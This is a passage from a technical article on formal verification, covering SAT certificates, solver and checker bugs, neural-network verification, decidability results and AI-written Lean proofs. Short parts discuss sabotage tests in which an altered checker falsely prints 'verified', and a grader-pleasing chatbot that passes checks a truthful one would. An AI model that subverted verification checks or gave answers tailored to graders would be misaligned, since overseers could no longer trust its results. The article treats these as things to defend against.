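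A proof system that can count can quickly prove that 10 officers cannot cover 11 audits if each officer does at most one. Each pair of an officer and an audit has a variable, which is 1 if that officer does that audit and 0 if not. Each audit's variables add up to at least 1, so all the variables together add up to at least 11. Each officer's variables add up to at most 1, so the total is at most 10, which is a contradiction.

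The original clauses only exclude pairs of audits, so the proof first has to derive the limit of 1 for each officer. For three audits a, b and c, the clauses mean that a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2(a + b + c) ≤ 3, so a + b + c is at most 1.5. Since the sum is a whole number, it is at most 1. The same method extends the limit to four audits, then five, and so on. Logicians call this proof system cutting planes.

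Adding new variables can also shorten the proof. The computer scientist Stephen Cook found a proof that removes one audit and one officer at a time. If the removed officer had one of the remaining audits, that audit goes to whoever had the removed audit. A new set of variables describes the smaller problem, and the proof repeats the step until one officer is left with two audits. Cook's proof needs on the order of n⁴ clauses for n officers. Grosof and colleagues reduced this to about 2.5n³. However, *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* (2017) reports limited success in building either cutting planes or new variables into practical solvers.

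These methods handle the pigeonhole principle, but no known method is fast on every formula. Many computer scientists assumed the exponential time hypothesis until two papers refuted it in October 2026. The hypothesis was that formulas with three variables per clause need time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. The best bound in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) has an exponent proportional to n/√log n when the number of clauses is proportional to n.

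This is a major theoretical result, but it will not speed up an audit. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates where the proved bound overtakes older methods on the related task of counting how many assignments satisfy each possible number of clauses. The crossover is at about 2¹⁰¹⁶ clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) still consider a weaker hypothesis plausible. If true, it would rule out an exponent of n⁰·⁹⁹, or any other power of n below 1.

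### Checking an answer without repeating the search

If the search finds a structure that satisfies the formulas, the structure itself is evidence that others can check. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) divides the numbers from 1 to 207 into five lists so that no list contains two different numbers and their sum. A SAT solver found the lists by solving a formula with 56,334 clauses. A reader can check them without the solver by confirming that each number appears exactly once and that none of the 10,609 pairs of different numbers with a sum of at most 207 is in the same list as its sum.

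When a solver finds no counterexample, the evidence has to be a certificate. Number the variables AB, AC, BA, BC, CA and CB from 1 to 6, and let a minus sign stand for "not". This is a complete certificate for the claim about Abbott, in a format called LRAT:

```
9 -1 0 4 7 1 5 0
10 0 9 2 8 3 6 0
```

The first line adds clause 9, "not AB". The zero marks the end of the clause, and the numbers after it are hints. To check the line, the checker assumes the opposite, that AB is true, and goes through clauses 4, 7, 1 and 5 in that order. The first three force the values of BA, AC and CA, and clause 5 then fails. The second line adds clause 10, which is empty and so can never be true. Clauses 9, 2, 8 and 3 force four values, and clause 6 fails. The checker does no searching, so it can be very small.

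An older format, DRAT, has no hints, so its checker has to find the relevant clauses itself. The same refutation in DRAT is "-1 0" followed by "0". SAT solvers commonly write DRAT, which a separate program can convert to LRAT. Users don't have to trust the conversion program, because a wrong hint makes the check fail.

Both formats also allow some clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, provided that adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Symmetry breaking needs such clauses. For example, a clause requiring the number 1 to have the first colour is false in most solutions to Schur's problem, but if any solution exists, swapping colours produces one where it is true. The solver can also use such clauses to define new variables, as in Cook's proof.

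Expressing symmetry breaking in DRAT is laborious. Heule's proof needs nearly a million clause additions for the five colours alone. VeriPB, a checker for pseudo-Boolean proofs, works with sums of true/false variables, as in the audit example. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) used it for arguments about odd and even numbers, which are impractical to record in DRAT. *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) added a rule for symmetries that works however the solver found them. With the method in *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025), recording the proof slows symmetry breaking by only a constant factor. A formally verified program, CakePB, then checks the result.

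### Two proofs too large to read

The largest certificates come from mathematics. Heule and colleagues split the numbers from 1 to 7,824 into two groups with no Pythagorean triple in either, and proved that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825 and therefore for any larger range. Heule proved that five colours are enough for Schur's problem up to 160 but not up to 161.

| | Pythagorean triples | Schur number five |
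|---|---|---|
| Cases at the first level | 1,000,000 | 10,330,615 |
| Solving | About 4 processor years | About 14 processor years |
| Time on a cluster | About 2 days | Less than 3 days |
| Size of the proof | Almost 200 terabytes in DRAT | About 2.2 petabytes in compressed LRAT |
| Checking | About 1.8 processor years | About 36 processor years, including conversion to LRAT |

Both proofs also have to establish that the cases together cover every possibility, since a single missing case could contain the counterexample.

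Almost nobody can download the 200-terabyte proof, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that lists the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and then check it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how another team did this. They converted the regenerated proof into a more detailed format, which took up 389 terabytes, and checked it with a formally verified program in 2,608 processor days. A company's policy check will usually produce a far smaller file, but the same approach suits an auditor who would rather rerun the solver than store its certificates.

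### Bugs in solvers and checkers

Certificates matter partly because solvers make mistakes. Researchers look for these mistakes by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. *Once4All* (2025), which uses language models to build generators for SMT formulas, distinguishes two serious kinds of bug. In the first, two solvers disagree on whether a formula is satisfiable, so one of them must be wrong. In the second, a solver correctly finds a formula satisfiable but returns values that don't satisfy it. A simple check of the values against the formula catches the second kind. The first kind is dangerous when the wrong answer is "unsatisfiable", because a user will take it as proof that no counterexample exists.

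Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found such errors in five solvers. One problem required a set B that contains 0, has only members from 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members in its union with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but Z3 reported that no such B exists. The answer-set solver clasp reported no solutions for a program that has two, and also reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed. Within three days of the reports, clasp's maintainers had fixed both reported bugs. Z3's maintainers had closed all three of theirs, two with a fix.

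Unverified proof checkers have bugs too. The program lrat-check accepted an empty clause with no hints, so a "proof" of one unsupported line could pass. A related tool, drat-trim, read −010 as −8, because many programming languages treat a number with a leading zero as base eight. It therefore found a contradiction between two unrelated variables.

The same problem affects other verification tools. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, a system for analysing C programs. It also found errors in commercial tools that chip companies rely on before approving a design for production.

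### What a certificate leaves to trust

A certificate removes the solver from the list of things to trust, but the encoding, the checker and the hardware remain.

*The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) distinguishes the choice of encoding from the program that implements it, and notes that nobody can formally guarantee that the chosen encoding matches the original conjecture. A wrong encoding, such as the reversed signing rule from the section on translation, could still have a perfect certificate. The program that writes the clauses is easier to review if it is short, like the 19-line C program used for Pythagorean triples. A team with a more complicated encoder can check its results against plain enumeration on small domains.

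A certificate may belong to a different problem from the one in the input file. The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an earlier assumption. If the only contradiction involved a withdrawn assumption, it returned "unsatisfiable" with a valid proof, which Philipp's verified checker accepted. The checker therefore has to read the original input and confirm that the proof uses only assumptions still in force. A similar mismatch can occur when two methods share a task. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) combines a SAT proof with an algebraic one for multiplication circuits, and proves that the SAT result is exactly the assumption used in the algebraic proof.

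A verified checker comes with a proof that if it accepts a certificate, the formula is unsatisfiable. Philipp had AI agents write two checkers for each of the main certificate formats, one in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one in Rust. The Rust checker for the LRAT format was as fast as a leading unverified checker. In tests with deliberate sabotage, every false LRAT proof was rejected. But one altered version of the checker could print "verified" for a proof it had rejected, because the code that prints the result was outside the verified part. Philipp's project now stops the build if that code changes. Users must also trust the compiler and the tool that verified the checker.

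A hardware memory error while the solver is running does little harm, because the checker should reject a damaged certificate. But an error during the check could turn a rejection into an acceptance. Running the check again on another machine makes this much less likely, and using a separately written checker also protects against software bugs.

### Certificates for SMT solvers

SMT solvers combine clauses with reasoning about numbers and other theories, so their certificates have to cover more kinds of steps. Some steps are easy to record. In the earlier example of two departments, the certificate only has to list the budget limit and the two lower bounds, each counted once, and the checker adds them up to find the contradiction. Steps that simplify a formula or apply a "for all" premise are harder to record consistently, because solvers have many special rules for them.

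*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the available proof formats. Z3's format covers only some of the theories Z3 supports, and it records reasoning in large steps. The solver cvc5 can write proofs in a more detailed format called CPC, which has a checker written in Lean. It can also use the standard format Alethe, which supports fewer theories. According to *PICID* (2025), the usual Alethe checker, Carcara, is mature but not formally verified.

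Producing these proofs can take a lot of computation. Shah and colleagues gave Z3 a minute for each query from existing software projects. On queries from the programming language Dafny, it solved 98.0 per cent without producing proofs and 66.5 per cent when producing them. On queries from Verus, which verifies Rust programs, the rate fell only from 99.8 to 97.7 per cent. Z3's high scores without proofs are unsurprising because developers had already used it to verify these projects. Program verifiers generally don't check solver proofs.

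Sundance takes the opposite approach: it has about 13,600 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for Z3, and always writes a proof. It solved 90.2 per cent of the Verus queries that its developers had set aside for testing, and 73.7 per cent of the Dafny queries. Its checker confirmed every proof in the evaluation except one, which timed out. However, the checker can pass steps about arithmetic and other theories to another SMT solver, which then has to be trusted.

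Philipp instead modified Z3 to write certificates that verified programs can check. These programs accepted certificates for all 3,726 queries from 20 software packages, in about the time the original verification took. The packages were Philipp's own, and the format was designed for queries like these, so we can't tell from this result how often it would work on other people's code. For now, a team that needs certificates should test its solver with proofs switched on before it commits to a language. If the claims are about a short list of objects and small numbers, the team can ground everything to clauses and use SAT tools, which are more mature.

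### Explaining a certificate to people

A certificate can pass a checker without helping an auditor understand the result, but the hints in an LRAT file can at least identify the premises the proof uses. The proof about Abbott signing for both or neither uses all eight clauses, so every rule contributes. If Abbott always signs for both, the contradiction needs only that rule, the requirement that someone signs for Abbott, and the two clauses denying a mutual pair with Abbott. The auditor can then see that the result would hold even if nobody were required to sign for Baker or Cole. A different proof of the same claim may use different premises, so the listed premises are sufficient but not always necessary.

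Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, trained a small neural network to explain financial compliance certificates in English. A second network reconstructs the certificate from the explanation, and a program compares the reconstruction with the original. On 420 test certificates, 90.0 per cent of the explanations passed, compared with 76.1 per cent for the best pair of general language models. An explanation passes if every fact recovered from it was in the certificate, so a passing explanation can still leave out something important. For a legal or financial decision, a fixed template is safer where one exists, because it copies the facts without using a model.

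Even the Pythagorean triples proof has a partial explanation. Because the two groups are interchangeable, Heule and colleagues put 2,520 in the first, and found that many other numbers up to 7,824 then have only one possible group. The numbers 5,180 and 5,865 must both be in the first group, and 625 and 7,800 in the second. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can't go in either group. Anyone can check the two sums by hand, but showing that the four numbers must be in those groups still requires the computation.

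## Checking a neural network by enumeration

The checks described so far examine an AI system's conclusions or the rules around it, but not the network that produces the conclusions. The network runs on a digital computer and its inputs have a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many possible inputs. In principle, a program could check the network exhaustively by running it on every input and recording the outputs.

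In principle, if the input size is fixed, some program could eventually answer any question about the outputs. Whether it would finish in a reasonable time depends on the number of inputs.

| Input | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Five sensor readings of 8 bits each | 2⁴⁰, about 10¹² |
| The same five readings as 32-bit numbers | 2¹⁶⁰, about 10⁴⁸ |
| A prompt of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
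| An image of 28 by 28 black or white pixels | 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶ |

A small network can process about two million inputs a second on one processor core, so checking every input in the first row takes less than six days. The other rows have too many inputs to check. Most strings of 20 tokens are gibberish, but excluding them would still leave too many. If only ten tokens were plausible at each position, 10²⁰ prompts would remain, and a computer that processed a million per second would need about three million years to check them.

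### A collision-avoidance network with 860,672 inputs

Enumeration has worked for ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Its designers computed a table of scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The table took up two gigabytes, too much for flight hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to approximate it in 2.4 megabytes. The networks accept readings between the table's entries, which makes their inputs practically continuous.

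Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, made enumeration possible by putting a layer in front of the network that rounds each reading to the nearest value in the original table. The distance to the other aircraft then has 32 possible values, two angles have 41 each, and two speeds have 4 each, which makes 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 cases. (Two further inputs only determine which of the networks runs.) Every set of readings rounds to one of these cases, so checking them all covers every possible input, provided that the aircraft also uses the rounding layer.

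| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 50 neurons | 7 layers of 100 neurons |
| Cases where the advisory matches the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| Time to run all 860,672 cases on one core | 0.384 seconds | 0.866 seconds |
| Time for the verifier ReluVal to check one property on several cores | 0.622 seconds | 171 seconds |

Once a program has recorded all the outputs, it can test any number of properties against them. The program runs the same code as the aircraft, so its checks cover errors in the computer's arithmetic. Many other verifiers assume ideal real numbers and can give a wrong result when the actual arithmetic differs. The rounding layer made the network only about 2 per cent slower.

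The results apply to networks that Jia and Rinard trained themselves, because the developers of ACAS Xu could not release their training data for regulatory reasons. The property in the comparison requires "strong left" when an intruder is nearby, even if the previous advisory was "weak right". (The paper's results section gives the required advisory as "weak right", and a program would check that version just as exactly.)

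A check must also account for rounding at the edges of a property's range. Jia and Rinard checked this property on the 60 table entries within its range. The range includes angles down to −0.4 radians, and the nearest table values are −0.314 and −0.471. A reading of −0.395 is within the range but rounds to −0.471, which is outside it and not among the 60. By the paper's definition, the check should include all 90 entries to which a reading within the range can round.

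Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a whole sequence of advisories and turns, so verifying a property of a single advisory does not establish that they will. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the method to entire encounters by rounding the aircraft's positions and searching backwards from unsafe states, and it finds the early prototype unsafe.

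### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Most verifiers treat the inputs as real numbers and analyse the network's structure instead of checking every input. The network's usual building block is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Deciding whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result Jia and Rinard credit to Guy Katz and colleagues.

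The problem is in NP because each ReLU is either on or off. Once someone specifies which ReLUs are on, the network is a linear function, and a program can quickly check whether a forbidden output is possible. But an original ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations.

It is also at least as hard as any other problem in NP, because a ReLU network can encode a SAT problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems built in this way. The earlier eight clauses about Abbott signing for both colleagues or neither can serve as an example:

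1. Each of the six variables, such as BA for "Baker signs for Abbott", becomes an input between 0 and 1.
2. Each clause becomes a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For BA ∨ CA, the neuron computes ReLU(1 − BA − CA). For ¬AB ∨ ¬BA, it computes ReLU(AB + BA − 1).
3. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so with inputs of 0 and 1 it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
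4. Two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these up, so it is zero only if every input is 0 or 1.

The clauses are satisfiable exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. For this network, which has 8 + 12 = 20 hidden neurons, no such input exists because the clauses contradict each other. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every SAT problem, including the pigeonhole formulas that ordinary solvers cannot solve in practice.

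### How verifiers avoid enumeration

The leading verifiers calculate limits on what each neuron can output. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the network outputs a + b. The claim is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron outputs at most 1, but this only limits the sum to 2. The verifier can get a better limit from straight lines, since a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2 over this range. These add up to 1, which proves the claim for infinitely many inputs at once.

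If the limits are too loose, the verifier picks a neuron, considers the cases "on" and "off" separately, and calculates tighter limits for each. This is called branch and bound. In the worst case, it splits on every neuron, but many neurons are always on or always off within the range in question and need no split. One of the competition's benchmarks uses networks that have been rewritten to have fewer of these stable neurons but the same outputs, which makes the same property harder to verify.

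Thirteen tools entered the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams entered the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner that year, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either proving the property or finding a counterexample for each.

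| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems the winner solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved every problem for the largest network, but only 62 per cent of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The benchmark excluded the easiest transformer problems, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Transformers are still harder to bound, because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The transformers in the benchmark were already simplified to two or three layers. Language models also use attention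 and are far larger.

The properties for the image classifiers are also narrow. A typical property is that small changes to the pixels of one particular photograph do not change its label. Some of the VGG16 problems involve changing a single pixel, and others involve changing all of them slightly. None of the properties requires the network to recognise every photograph of a dog, because nobody has a formula for that set.

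Some reported proofs may be wrong. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the competition's winner. But the designers had excluded most problems with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" could have got the same score. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect answer from the winner, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. They call certificates a long-term goal, but the competition doesn't require them yet. Certificates would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which Claude Code wrote over two months. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded errors.

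### Inputs of unlimited size

If prompts can have any length, there are infinitely many inputs, and whether a network has a given property may be undecidable. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects texts will accept at least one text. A verifier has to answer questions of this form. For example, to check that a filter accepts only well-formed messages, it looks for a malformed message that the filter accepts.

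It is undecidable whether a transformer accepts at least one text if the transformer has unlimited precision and uses hardmax, a simplified form of attention in which each position uses only the positions with the highest score. The proof also needs a small ReLU network to compute the scores, and position codes that contain running totals. Such a transformer can check whether a text describes a valid arrangement of tiles in a triangle, where neighbouring tiles have to match, by using attention to look up each tile's neighbours. No program can tell, for every set of tiles, whether a valid arrangement of some size exists, so no program can tell, for every such transformer, whether it accepts at least one text. The result still holds if the precision is limited to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

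If a network computes with a fixed number of bits, it is decidable whether it accepts at least one text. Sälzer and colleagues prove that if the network's position codes repeat with a fixed period, any extremely long text it accepts can be shortened without changing the verdict, by removing a stretch whose length is a multiple of that period. So if the network accepts anything, it accepts a text whose length is at most exponential in a polynomial of the network's size. This theorem gives a sufficient scope, as the one for EPR does, but the scope is far too large to enumerate.

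Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, prove similar results for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the officers in a graph of sign-offs. Each layer computes new numbers for an officer from the officer's own numbers and the sums of their neighbours' numbers. The problem is to decide whether any company, of whatever size, could have an officer that the network accepts.

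Here the activation function, rather than the number of bits, limits the possible outputs. The truncated ReLU turns everything above 1 into 1. If the weights are fractions, each layer has only finitely many possible outputs, however large the company. For example, a layer that adds a tenth for each colleague an officer signs for, and stops at 1, has eleven possible outputs. Having finitely many outputs makes it possible to translate the network into a logic that counts neighbours. The argument would fail with a weight such as √2, because the outputs could take infinitely many values.

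| Network | Restrictions | Does it accept any input? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder with hardmax | No limit on text length; precision unlimited or growing with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Any computable transformer encoder | Texts of at most n tokens | Decidable; for classes that include the encoders above, NP-complete if the input spells out n as n marks, NEXPTIME-complete if it gives n in binary |
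| Transformer encoder with softmax or hardmax | Fixed number of bits, repeating position codes | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Transformer encoder | Fixed number of bits, any position codes | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Graph network | Truncated ReLU, sums over neighbours only | PSPACE-complete (solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) |
| Graph network | Ordinary ReLU, sums over neighbours along outgoing links only | NEXPTIME-complete |
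| Graph network | Ordinary ReLU, sums over neighbours in both directions | Undecidable |
| Graph network | Truncated ReLU, sums over neighbours in both directions and over the whole graph | Undecidable |

The last row shows that limiting each node to finitely many values does not always make a network checkable, because the graph can be of any size. For transformers, a fixed number of bits is enough, so the argument that a digital network is always checkable in principle still holds, even for prompts of unlimited length. Sälzer and colleagues do not know whether their undecidability and hardness results also hold for softmax, the commonly used form of attention. They also study only encoders, whereas chatbots generate text one token at a time.

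### A query language for classifiers

Even with unlimited computing power, someone has to state what to check. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) proposes a language called FOIL for asking questions about a classifier with yes/no inputs. FOIL is first-order logic with two relations. Its objects are descriptions of a case in which each feature is 1, 0 or ⊥ (unknown).

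- Pos(x) means that x has no unknown features and the model accepts it.
- x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x on everything x specifies, and may fill in some of its unknowns.

In their example, a bank's model decides on loans from seven features, of which the fifth is "has kids" and the sixth is "is married". This query asks whether the model would give a loan to any married person without children:

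∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x)

The domain has 3⁷ = 2,187 descriptions, so a program could try them all. FOIL queries can also determine which features were enough to decide a case, or whether two applicants who differ only in a protected feature, such as age, get different decisions.

The existential fragment of FOIL allows "there exists" but not "for all". It cannot express that a description x is complete, which full FOIL writes as ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y). The proof compares two models that reject everyone, one with two features and one with those two plus a third. Any existential formula that is true of (1, 0) in the first model is also true of (1, 0, ⊥) in the second, because the same witnesses still work if their third feature is unknown. But (1, 0) is complete and (1, 0, ⊥) is not, so no existential formula can define completeness.

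A decision tree classifies a case by testing one feature after another. Any fixed query that is in the existential fragment or uses only "for all" takes polynomial time on decision trees. In full FOIL, however, one can also ask whether an incomplete application can be filled in so that the model accepts it and would still accept it after a change to any single feature, and this query is NP-hard on decision trees. A natural question can therefore be infeasible to answer even for a kind of model that people often call interpretable. For neural networks, even ∃x Pos(x) is NP-hard, since it amounts to deciding whether a formula is satisfiable.

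Many practical queries are still fast. Arenas and colleagues ran 60 random queries on trees with up to 350 features and 1,000 leaves, and none took longer than 2.5 seconds. With 350 features there are about 10¹⁶⁷ descriptions, so the program works on the tree itself instead of listing them. It also handles numeric features without changing what the model does. If a tree tests only whether age is at most 16 or at most 24, it treats 17 and 19 the same. A query about people aged up to 18 adds one more threshold, which gives four age ranges that cover every case exactly. Jia and Rinard had to add a rounding layer because their network responds to small differences across the whole input range.

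FOIL cannot express counting, which some popular measures of a feature's importance require. It inspired the language in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023).

### From outputs to truth and intent

FOIL can express that the model accepts an applicant, but not that the applicant will repay the loan, because neither of its relations describes the world. A designer can add a relation for the correct answers, as Jia and Rinard in effect did when they compared their networks with the original table. The check then covers only the cases in the table, and the table may be wrong. Nobody has such a table for everything people ask a chatbot. It is more practical to check individual answers with a separate solver, as Amazon's service does for company policies.

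One of the competition's benchmarks shows that a checkable property can be far from its purpose. Its designers wanted assurance that chatbots disclose that they are not human when someone asks, and that they do not give harmful medical advice. The benchmark converts each relevant sentence and its paraphrases into points with 30 coordinates and draws a box around them. A verifier then checks whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The two best tools settled all 1,080 boxes, proving the classifier correct on 418 and finding counterexamples in the other 662. A proof means that the classifier will recognise any question within the box, but the chatbot could still answer it falsely. Some counterexamples may not matter in practice, because the point may not correspond to any sentence.

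Claims about intent are also hard to check, because the truth of a FOIL formula depends only on which inputs the model accepts. Two models that give the same outputs for all inputs therefore satisfy the same formulas. Suppose developers train one chatbot to give true answers and another to give answers that human graders believe. If the graders can recognise the truth for every prompt in the check, both chatbots may give identical answers and pass, but they may differ on questions that the graders cannot judge. An exhaustive check could detect this only if it included those questions and someone already knew the right answers.

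## When to use general proof checking instead

The methods so far restrict the language or the domain so that a program can find the answer by itself. But an auditor who receives one conclusion from an AI system doesn't need a program that can settle every question of that kind. The AI system only has to supply a proof, which a separate program can check. This works even in logics where provability is undecidable, because checking a given proof is mechanical.

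In first-order logic, for example, a proof is a finite list of lines, and each line must be a premise or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A checker goes through the lines once and stops. Only searching for a proof is undecidable, since no general method can determine in advance how long the shortest proof will be, or whether one exists.

Richer logics can state claims about chains of unlimited length or committees of every size, and their proofs can still be checked. But Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of checkable rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof.

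### A Lean proof for every finite office

The earlier claim that a walk from officer to signatory must revisit someone in every finite company is beyond any bounded check, but a proof in Lean takes four lines:

```lean
theorem walk_repeats {Officer : Type} [Finite Officer]
    (signer : Officer → Officer) (start : Officer) :
    ∃ i j : ℕ, i ≠ j ∧ signer^[i] start = signer^[j] start :=
  Finite.exists_ne_map_eq_of_infinite (fun n => signer^[n] start)
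```

The first three lines are the statement. `Officer` can be any finite collection, and `signer` assigns each officer one person who signs off their payments. (Lean can derive such a choice from the rule that everyone has a signatory.) `signer^[i] start` is the officer that the walk reaches after i steps. According to the statement, two different numbers of steps lead to the same officer, so the walk from the earlier step to the later one is a loop.

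The last line is the proof. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type "whole number". A small program called the kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement:

1. The kernel looks up the library theorem that the last line names, which it has already checked. This is a form of the pigeonhole principle: a function from an infinite collection to a finite one gives the same value for two different inputs.
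2. It confirms that the theorem's conditions hold. The library contains a proof that there are infinitely many whole numbers, and `[Finite Officer]` supplies the assumption that the office is finite.
3. It substitutes the function that takes n to the officer reached after n steps.
4. The result is that two different numbers lead to the same officer. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

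If someone deletes `[Finite Officer]`, the second step fails and Lean rejects the proof. This is correct, because the claim can be false in a company with infinitely many officers.

A person or an AI system can find a proof by any method, including guessing. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs therefore suits language models well. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. A reviewer still has to read the statement to check that it translates the original claim faithfully, which matters as much here as in a finite domain. The reviewer should also have Lean list the axioms the proof uses, since the list includes any that the author added and shows whether the author left a gap. Rerunning the proof through a separately written checker guards against bugs in Lean's kernel.

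### What AI has changed

Until recently, the main objection to general proof checking was the labour of writing proofs. AI systems now do much of that work, including for problems that no person had solved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

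The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines long, so nobody could referee it by reading. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with further computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His checks also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions and a 76,000-line version of the proof, posted five days after the first. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, so people can read the statement and its definitions and let Lean's kernel check the proof.

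AI systems also formalise existing proofs. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced a machine-checkable version of Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof, which originally took months to verify.

For software, the largest example is a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that pass generated inputs to a library and check for crashes. The researchers turned each test's expected outcome into a theorem that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes'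 *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved this for 239 tests. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

The size limit makes the domain finite, but the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so they can't all be checked one by one. The proofs cover all of these inputs through reasoning about the code.

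The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) also reports this figure. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

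The theorem covers only a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in, running with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. It does not cover faulty hardware. It is also a modest claim about each library. A compression library that returned the wrong data would satisfy it, unless the original test contained an assertion about the data. For the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude proved the stronger claim that the code follows its published standard.

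Sometimes no formal standard exists. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. To test the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the usual one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases and differed in roughly 850, all of them known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed these differences because it only relates the interpreter to the description.

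Other teams have since extended the method to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux. Both projects check the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved key security properties of the software behind the messaging protocol Signal. The proofs apply to the software's unmodified Arm machine code and show, for example, that the protocol authenticates its users.

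### Choosing a route

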